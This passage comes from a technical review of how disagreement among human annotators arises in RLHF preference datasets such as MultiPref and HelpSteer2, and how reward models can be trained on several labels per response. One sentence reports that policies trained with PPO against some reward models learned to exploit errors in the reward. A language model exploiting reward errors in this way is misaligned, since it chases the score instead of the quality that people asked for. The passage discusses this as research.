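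Ordinary mistakes could produce similar rates of disagreement, so these rates don't show that tastes differ. If all annotators had the same tastes but each independently picked the wrong response 10% of the time, groups of three would disagree on 27% of pairs and groups of four on 34%.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, choosing as many causes as applied. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is respectable given that two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same causes.

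| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

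Each column adds up to about 160%. Many pairs have more than one cause, and the table seems to count refusals twice, once by reason and once by the kind of comparison. The samples are also small. If the percentages come from the 50 pairs, 24% is 12 pairs, and the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 37%.

Some of the examples are clearly matters of taste. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to a kind of database software, is underspecified. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server, while the other response displayed the command line that a real server would show. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and even careful annotators could not tell which one the user meant.

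In the errors category, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators disagree because errors can be hard to detect or because people differ on how much they matter. In one example, a user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss this. The table doesn't separate missed flaws from flaws that everyone saw but weighed differently.

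Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, interprets the result as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. But the 14% and 24% in the table refer to errors in the responses. When annotators disagree about a response with a false statement, the one who objects to it may have made no mistake. The table also has no separate category for wrong clicks and misread prompts, so it doesn't show how often annotators were mistaken.

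The coders also had to infer the cause of each disagreement from the prompt and the responses. They could see that one response was much longer than the other, but not that an annotator had skipped its last paragraph. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length or format, so coders can nearly always name one of these as the cause. Coding some pairs on which annotators agreed would help show whether these differences are more common when annotators disagree. If coders named verbosity as an important difference in 40% of those pairs too, verbosity would explain little of the disagreement.

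### Noise or taste

Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in HelpSteer3, where they blame large disagreements on something an annotator missed or misunderstood. Three researchers who worked on the HelpSteer datasets also worked with Zhang.

Both views could be right, because they apply to different disagreements. The HelpSteer3 claim is about responses on which even the three closest verdicts are far apart, such as "slightly helpful" and "perfectly helpful", while Zhang and colleagues included much milder conflicts. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues allowed gaps of up to two points, partly because they accepted that smaller differences can reflect personal preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues wrote that a large gap could also mean the task was too subjective.

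The HelpSteer2 ratings are better evidence for the HelpSteer3 view than the team's informal reading of early feedback. Annotators rated correctness separately from helpfulness, and correctness is mostly a matter of fact. If differences in taste caused most of the disagreement about helpfulness, annotators should have agreed considerably more about correctness. At the start of the project, the kappas were almost identical, 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness. Annotators may have let their overall impression of a response influence both ratings, but many of them probably noticed different errors.

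In the final dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity. This low correlation is compatible with verbosity being the most common cause of disagreement. If half of the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, length can divide them on many pairs without affecting the average score much, because their preferences cancel out.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of one response, including ratings from HelpSteer2, often form polarised groups. This is evidence against random noise, which would usually scatter ratings around a single value. It isn't evidence of different tastes, though, because a missed flaw also splits annotators into two groups. For example, those who notice a dangerous dose give the response a 1, while those who miss it give it a 5.

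Counting the dissenters has the same weakness. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out items with only three annotators because a lone dissent may be a wrong click, and cites an estimate that two random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. That estimate is about right for wrong clicks. If each person clicks wrongly 1% of the time, two particular people both do so once in 10,000 items. But people overlook subtle flaws much more often. If four annotators each independently have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that exactly two notice it is 35%, the same as the chance that exactly one does. An even split could easily mean that half the annotators missed the flaw.

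Clearer guidelines can remove some confusion before the main annotation starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find ambiguous rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and the paper concluded that the remaining disagreements were real differences rather than the result of unclear guidelines. However, complete disagreement is too rare to show whether ordinary mistakes are common. Five people who each mislabeled 10% of items would almost never give five different labels, yet exactly one of them would be wrong on about a third of the items.

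Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the same items always cause disagreement. They had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses, with two people on each pair. Each person rated the responses one at a time and also compared them directly, on separate occasions. If two people disagree about a pair because their tastes differ, they should disagree in both formats.

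Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the items people disagreed about when rating responses were mostly not the ones they disagreed about when choosing between responses directly. The amount of disagreement in one format had a correlation of just 0.2 with the amount in the other, and the overlap between the most disputed items in each was 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were all the same. People also contradicted themselves, since their ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice on just 60% of pairs. Two people who compared the same responses directly agreed about as often, on 59%. The difference is somewhat larger in weighted kappa, 0.50 against 0.40.

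Part of this instability comes from the method. Preferences calculated from two ratings are noisier, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Even so, their results are hard to explain if most disagreement comes from stable tastes. Pooling all four judgements of the most disputed pairs still produced no clear answer, and they thought it would help about as much as discarding those pairs.

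The dispute is also partly about definitions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logical inconsistencies as errors and counts differences as genuine disagreement only if the core preference stays intact. If two people choose opposite responses because one likes lists and the other likes paragraphs, their disagreement wouldn't meet that definition, although Zhang and colleagues would consider it a typical case.

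An experiment could sort many disagreements into mistakes, missed flaws and different tastes. Researchers could take pairs on which annotators disagreed and have the same people judge them again after a few days, without seeing their earlier answers. Annotators who change their minds probably made a slip or had no firm preference. The researchers could then show the remaining annotators the comments of those who chose the other response. An annotator who reads that a drug dose is wrong, checks it and switches had missed a flaw, while one who reads that the answer is too long and still prefers it has a different taste. Some people would switch to be agreeable, so the researchers should include a few false comments to see how often that happens, as Riley and colleagues did with planted translation errors.

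### Labels without a stable preference

An annotator might also have no real preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats answers people made up on the spot as settled views. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about and gave different answers when asked again.

Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. When the prompt was "Hello", one annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

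Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. These labels are their interpretations. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

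They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The best-known result in the paper is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated this ratio for each annotator and theme:

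inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

A low ratio means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio, so "removing highly inconsistent annotators" meant removing half the annotators. They repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the full group, and labelled each prompt as harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the threshold.

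The 18.6% in the abstract and main text is hard to match with the appendix. There, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The figure would fit either 17 changes among about 91 prompts or all 28 changes among about 150. In the second case, keeping only the more consistent half would have changed the label for only about 11% of prompts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some labels too, especially for prompts rated close to 50, so the effect of inconsistency itself is smaller than either percentage.

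A more basic problem with the ratio is that it compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts, and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a request for help hurting an animal 90 and a question about recognising animal abuse 10 has a higher variance within the theme than one who rates both 90, but may be making better distinctions.

This could help explain why Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Annotators who rate everything on a dangerous-sounding theme as very harmful will appear both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the gap as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13.2 points.

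The repeated PRISM scores don't have this problem, and repeating items is also a cheap way to check whether annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Their models found no background characteristic that predicted inconsistency well, so a company can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting a particular kind of person. Repeats won't reveal mistakes that an annotator makes consistently, such as always overlooking wrong doses or taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company meant "informative".

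### More than one acceptable response

Annotators can also have opposite preferences because both responses are acceptable and the form makes them choose one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If annotators have to pick one, a majority vote makes the other look like a mistake.

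Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge AI responses to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, work and language. Three participants judged each prompt, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. A company that kept only the most popular response would discard other acceptable ones, and on 41% of prompts it would have to break a tie to choose one.

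The 79% is weak evidence that people agreed on several responses, because general leniency would produce nearly the same figure. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted practical career advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principles against career obligations, because it gave realistic options.

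Two acceptable responses may not be equally good. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Asking only whether responses are acceptable would miss these preferences, while forcing a choice makes annotators report a preference even when they have none. Asking annotators both which response they prefer, if either, and whether each is acceptable would avoid both problems.

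Chua and colleagues argue that a larger or more diverse group of annotators wouldn't solve the problem by itself. More annotators would give a better estimate of how many people accept each response, but a rule that picks one winner would still discard the other responses.

### What extra annotators can resolve

Extra annotators help most with random slips, because the majority outvotes whoever slipped. For missed flaws, the benefit depends on how the company combines the judgements. Suppose each annotator independently has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong dose. With five annotators, the chance that at least one notices it is 92%, but the chance that a majority does is only 32%. With 25, at least one is almost certain to notice it, but the chance that a majority does falls to 15%. A company that goes by majority vote would therefore become more confident that the flaw isn't there as it added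 annotators.

| Reason for disagreement | What more annotators provide | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong click or misreading | A majority that outvotes the mistake | More labels |
| Flaw that some people missed | A better chance that someone reports it | Checking the complaint and rating again |
| Same flaw, weighed differently | An estimate of how serious people think it is | A decision about how much it should count |
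| Different tastes | An estimate of how common each taste is | Nothing, though the model can adapt to the user |
| Underspecified prompt | Examples of different readings | Asking the user |
| No stable preference | A steadier average with little meaning | Repeating items and dropping unstable labels |
| Several acceptable responses | Evidence that each is acceptable, if the form allows it | Keeping all of them |

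A few annotators per response give only a rough estimate of how users' tastes differ. If users are evenly divided between two responses, four annotators will split two and two just 37.5% of the time, and all four will prefer the same response 12.5% of the time. The company doesn't need several people on the same response to learn about common tastes, because it can have each annotator judge many different pairs and see who regularly prefers the shorter answer. To find a wrong dose in a particular response, however, someone has to read that response.

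## Training reward models on several judgements per response

Suppose four annotators compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. A company can train its reward model on all four labels, on the majority label alone, or on one label picked at random. The choice affects how far apart the model learns to score the two responses.

### From votes to a reward gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, let p be the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. If the company trains on all four labels, the total penalty for the pair is

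−3 ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.75. The reward gap that produces this probability is ln 3, or about 1.1. The company could also replace the four votes with one soft label of 0.75, the share of annotators who preferred A. The penalty is then a quarter as large but has its minimum in the same place. Soft labels therefore teach the same gap, and only change how heavily the pair counts beside pairs with fewer annotators.

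With a single majority label, the penalty keeps falling however large the gap gets, from 0.29 at a gap of 1.1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The gap stays finite in practice because developers stop training and because the model has to score thousands of other responses with the same parameters.

A reward model generalises across similar pairs, so the overall split of labels across those pairs matters. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring a polite answer to a curt one. If a company trains on every label, or on one random label per pair, about 70% of the labels favour the polite answer, and the reward gap that best fits them is 0.85. If it trains on the majority label of five annotators, about 84% favour the polite answer, and the best-fitting gap is 1.64. The majority labels exaggerate how widely people share the preference, but the polite answer gets the higher reward either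 way. Best-of-N selection may hardly be affected, because it depends only on which response scores highest, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps.

Pooling labels limits how much one annotator's strong objection can count, because however strong it is, she can't choose the other response more than 100% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own reward for each response, and shows that training a single reward model on everyone's labels fits it to the average of their individual choice probabilities. Suppose three annotators mildly prefer response A to response B, with a personal reward gap of 1, so each chooses A 73% of the time. The fourth has found a dangerous dose in A. Her gap is −5, so she chooses A less than 1% of the time. The average probability of choosing A is 55%, so the reward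 model learns to score A slightly higher. The average of the four personal gaps is −0.5, which would have put B ahead.

### Vote counts as targets

Three votes out of four are weak evidence that 75% of people prefer A. If people were evenly divided, four annotators would still split three to one in A's favour a quarter of the time. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, therefore pulled small vote counts towards one half. Their target probability is

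(v_A + c) / (v_A + v_B + 2c)

where v_A and v_B are the votes for each response and c sets how strong the pull is. With c = 1, a vote of 3–1 gives a target of 0.67 and a reward gap of 0.69 instead of 1.1.

One test of vote-based targets used readers' votes for Reddit comments. A vote of 101–9 becomes a target of 0.91 and a vote of 15–14 becomes 0.52, whereas ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) treats the winner as certainly better in both cases. An AI judge compared the trained models' responses with those of the same model before preference training. On one set of prompts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with vote-based targets won 55.4% of these comparisons, and the same model trained with ordinary DPO won 32.7%.

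Most of that gain didn't require vote counts. When Cho and colleagues treated every label as having a 30% chance of being wrong, the LLaMA model had a win rate of 52.1%. The same correction lowered a smaller Pythia model's win rate to 49.6%, from 55.9% with ordinary DPO, while vote-based targets gave 57.1%. Vote counts were the safer choice across the two models, although their advantage over ordinary DPO on Pythia is within the margin of error.

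Matching the vote share can also be the wrong goal when the aim is to generate good text. In standard RLHF, training multiplies the likelihood of the higher-reward response, relative to the other, by an amount that grows with the reward gap. Suppose that amount is e to the power of the gap, and a weak response starts out four times as likely as a good one. If three of four annotators prefer the good one, matching the vote share gives a gap of ln 3, which multiplies the good response's relative likelihood by 3 and leaves the weak one more likely. Majority labels could easily produce a gap of 3, which would multiply it by about 20 and make the good response more likely.

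*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shows, in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, that a method can fit the soft labels accurately and still favour low-reward actions because the training data contains so many of them. It proposes multiplying the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the winner's share of the votes, and then training as if the winner were certain. A unanimous vote leaves the gap unchanged, a 3–1 vote halves it, and an even split reduces it to zero, so the pair has no effect. AI models supplied the soft labels in these experiments, so the results can't show how well the method works for human disagreement.

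### Easy and hard comparisons

A company can also use agreement between annotators to choose which pairs to train on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. From a dataset of 64,832 human judgements, they kept the comparisons that more than one annotator had judged. In one of these, 22 annotators split 11–11, and in another, all 22 chose the same summary.

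Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the comparisons with the highest annotator agreement, one those with the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate, though Gooding and Mansoor show the accuracies only as curves.

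They also checked how well each model's rewards matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
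| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise how well the spread did on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly. But it did less than half as well as the highest-agreement set on factual consistency, and the random sample had the best average across the four qualities. They acknowledge that the spread and the random sample had similar levels of agreement. Yet for one quality, one of these two sets produced a correlation of 0.35 and the other 0.69, so many of the other differences may be due to chance.

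Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarisation model and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. The spread again gave the best scores before the model began to overfit, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set did not improve scores on two of the three measures.

Gooding and Mansoor attribute the pattern to the difference in quality between the two summaries. When one is much worse, annotators agree, but the reward model learns only something obvious. When the two are equally good, the label is close to random. They suggest generating the obvious pairs automatically and saving annotators' time for the harder ones.

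The experiment compares kinds of pairs, so it doesn't show whether a second label on the same pair is useful. Measuring agreement requires several annotators per pair, but the random sample, which doesn't need that measurement, did about as well as the best of the selected sets.

### Majority, all labels or one

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the same pairs, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They tested the models on 500 other pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, accuracy was 0.663 with majority labels and 0.648 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.683 with majority labels and 0.678 with all labels. With 500 test pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

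The rewards changed as the theory predicts. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, also included single labels in a test on user traffic. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two responses. The developers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all three labels for every pair, or on one random label per pair. The table gives the accuracy of the models that score one response at a time.

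| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous test pairs | Accuracy on one random label per test pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All three labels | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random label | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Training on one label per pair worked about as well as training on three. The same was true of models that read both responses together, which scored between 72.1% and 72.9% on the unanimous pairs after training, up from 67.1%. The extra labels made almost no difference because random errors in single labels largely cancel out over many pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which used Gemini to simulate annotators, relies on the same principle. With a suitable penalty, a model trained on one label per pair still learns the true vote share on average.

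Extra annotators were far more useful for testing than for training. The improvement of about four points on unanimous pairs almost disappears when the test uses one random label per pair. If three annotators split two to one, a random one of their labels matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority would score 67% on these pairs. Getting four more majority verdicts right per 100 of these pairs would raise a model's score by only 1.3 points.

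The developers caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Their test would also mark a model wrong on a pair for penalising a flaw that two of the three annotators missed.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found larger differences between the rules for combining ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on the results with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

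| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that majority votes suppress. The poor result for unanimous ratings has a simpler explanation. People disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, and removing those leaves little to train on. Keeping every rating separate also provides about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response. But averaging, like majority voting, gives only one example per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This is probably because an average still reflects a lone objection that a majority vote would discard.

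Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned people's judgements more accurately, because a rule that made the model overcautious would also lower toxicity. *CharacterFlywheel* measured agreement with people directly and found no advantage in keeping all the labels.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, found that two models can predict the majority label equally well but differ greatly in how closely they match the full spread of labels. A model that predicted the spread matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, although the gap between the two groups stayed the same. A company gains little from predicting the spread if it only wants to know which response most people prefer, but it gains more if it wants to know when people will disagree.

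### A near tie and a split

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify response pairs that divide people, treating a small gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement. They measured how well this worked with the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438. Two much larger published reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

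A single score per response can't distinguish two nearly identical responses from two that divide annotators. Suppose four annotators find two responses almost identical and each picks one more or less at random, splitting the vote 2–2. For a different pair, two annotators strongly prefer the long answer and two strongly prefer the short one. The reward gap that best fits the votes is 0 for both pairs. Averaging ratings causes the same problem, since ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 3 and ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 both average 3.

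The models often scored two responses far apart even when annotators disagreed about which was better. A model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When each response had an annotator who strongly preferred it, the average gap was 1.34, close to the gap for an agreed winner. Pairs that divide people often differ in obvious ways, such as when one response answers and the other refuses, and the model apparently scores one response higher because of these differences.

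Zhang and colleagues therefore had the reward model predict two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean is the reward that an average annotator would give, and σ is how much annotators vary. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

standard deviation = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. They estimate ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar responses similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these labels are close to the annotators' actual labels.

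For example, suppose the two responses have the same mean and ρ is 0. The predicted labels depend heavily on σ:

| Label | σ = 0.3 for both responses | σ = 2 for both responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 76% | 14% |
| Slight preference, either way | 24% | 26% |
| Significant preference, either way | Under 0.1% | 60% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of 0. The model with standard deviations treats the left pair as a near tie and the right pair as a split.

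On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC to 0.615 and left accuracy about the same, at 0.664. On HelpSteer2, the AUROC was 0.582, and a model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. These models are better than guessing but still often wrong. An AUROC of 0.615 means that a pair with strongly diverging preferences ranks below a pair without them nearly 40% of the time.

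The predictions seem to detect divisive requests more than flaws that some annotators missed. When Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model to rank prompts in a public benchmark, 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts had one response that complied and one that refused, and eight more were underspecified. A model can often recognise a controversial request from the text, but to predict that one annotator in four will notice a wrong dose, it would have to recognise that the dose is wrong.

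### Anchors for the mean and the spread

Models with a mean and a standard deviation have a weakness when they learn only from which response won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the probability that A wins as

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. The denominator is 1, so A wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 6 and 8 give exactly the same probability. Adding a constant to both means also changes nothing. However many preferences the company collects, they can't show which of these versions is right. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

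This proof is limited, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten doesn't change which responses have the largest spread. It also doesn't fully apply to Zhang and colleagues' model, because they trained on ties and on the strength of preferences. With their thresholds fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, multiplying everything by ten would turn most ties and slight preferences into significant preferences. Still, a win or a loss gives little information about the spread, and an even vote between two responses with equal means gives none, because the predicted probability is 50% for any standard deviation.

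Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two anchor labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. Together they amount to calling the response bad, normal or good. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above −1 and 16% put it above 1, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

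In a simulation where the true means and spreads were known, the anchors helped the model recover both. For real responses, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from one of two DeepSeek models, and set the thresholds so that a quarter of the responses counted as bad and a quarter as good. The preference labels in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 came from people. In a fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, the labels came from ten reward models, so results on it can't show how the method handles human disagreement.

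The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, for seven of their comparisons on human preferences. The last column shows the range across the three sources of anchors.

| Training data and model size | Soft labels | Majority labels | Mean and spread | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
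| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in four of the seven rows and lost in three, so keeping the vote share didn't reliably make a model more accurate, but it usually made the predicted probabilities more realistic. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, which uses human preferences, the 8B model trained on MultiPref had an average squared error of 0.234 with soft labels and 0.275 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. On HelpSteer2, however, the 8B model had the lower error with majority labels.

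The best version with anchors scored highest in every row, but the anchors also bring in knowledge from other AI systems. The reward model that supplied some of the anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. No model in the comparison combined the anchors with an ordinary single score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling the spread and how much from copying a stronger judge. The gains were smaller on PPE-P, where the 8B model trained on MultiPref scored 60.4% with soft labels and 60.5% to 61.3% with anchors.

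The anchors for each response also came from a single AI score, so the spread the model learns from them mostly reflects its own uncertainty about that score rather than how much people differ. Human annotators could supply the anchors instead, but the company would have to pay for ratings as well as preferences.

Fang and colleagues next used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model. For best-of-N, they generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, had each reward model pick one, and scored the picks with a larger reward model. The reward models with anchors picked better responses than the others, which performed about equally. They also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Language models trained with the anchored reward models stayed stable, while those trained with reward models that used majority labels or an unanchored spread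 soon got worse, because they had learned to exploit errors in the reward. This may be the clearest advantage of soft labels over majority labels in these experiments. However, the larger reward model stood in for human judgement throughout and could share some of the same errors.

Selection worked better when it penalised uncertainty. Fang and colleagues scored each response by a low point on its reward distribution instead of the mean. At the 10th percentile, for instance, the score is r − 1.28s, where r is the mean and s is the standard deviation. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.72, and loses to one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores 1.12. If some of the spread comes from flaws that only a few annotators noticed, this method gives their objections more weight than an average does. It also penalises responses that some people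 love and others merely dislike.

Another approach is to combine several reward models into one. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robots, using preferences from crowdworkers. Its model has four experts that score each movement differently, and it mixes their scores according to the movement. It had the best average result in all three groups of tasks, though not in every task. Because the mixture doesn't depend on who judged the movement, the model gives each movement a single score even when people disagree about it.

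### What the numbers leave out

All these methods start from ratings or votes, and no rule for combining numbers can recover which flaw each annotator noticed. The physicist and the teacher both gave the answer about the blue sky a 3, but for different reasons. Because their ratings are identical, there is no spread between them, so even a model that predicts the spread of ratings can't capture this difference.

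Separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity would narrow this down. If the physicist had given a low rating for correctness, the company would know that she had found an error, but not that the error was crediting Newton.

A reward model can sometimes learn to penalise a flaw that no annotator names, if responses with that flaw lose more often. Whether they do depends on how many annotators notice the flaw and which response the others prefer. Suppose 40% of annotators notice a wrong dose and reject the response, while 90% of the rest prefer it because it is clearer. Then 54% of all annotators prefer the response with the wrong dose. Training on all labels teaches the reward model to favour that response slightly, and training on majority labels teaches it a stronger preference.

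Exchanging reasons can change annotators' votes. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers behind the summary dataset agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Some may have given in to a colleague, but discussion also lets one person point out a false statement that another overlooked. Training a reward model on the original votes would leave out that information.

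## Training on written feedback from several annotators

When three annotators comment on a response, one may raise a point that the others don't. NVIDIA researchers included such points when they trained a feedback model on the HelpSteer3 comments, because the model learns from each annotator's whole comment. They later used the same comments to train a reward model but left these points out, so that it learns only about topics that every annotator of a response mentioned.

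### Several comments on one response

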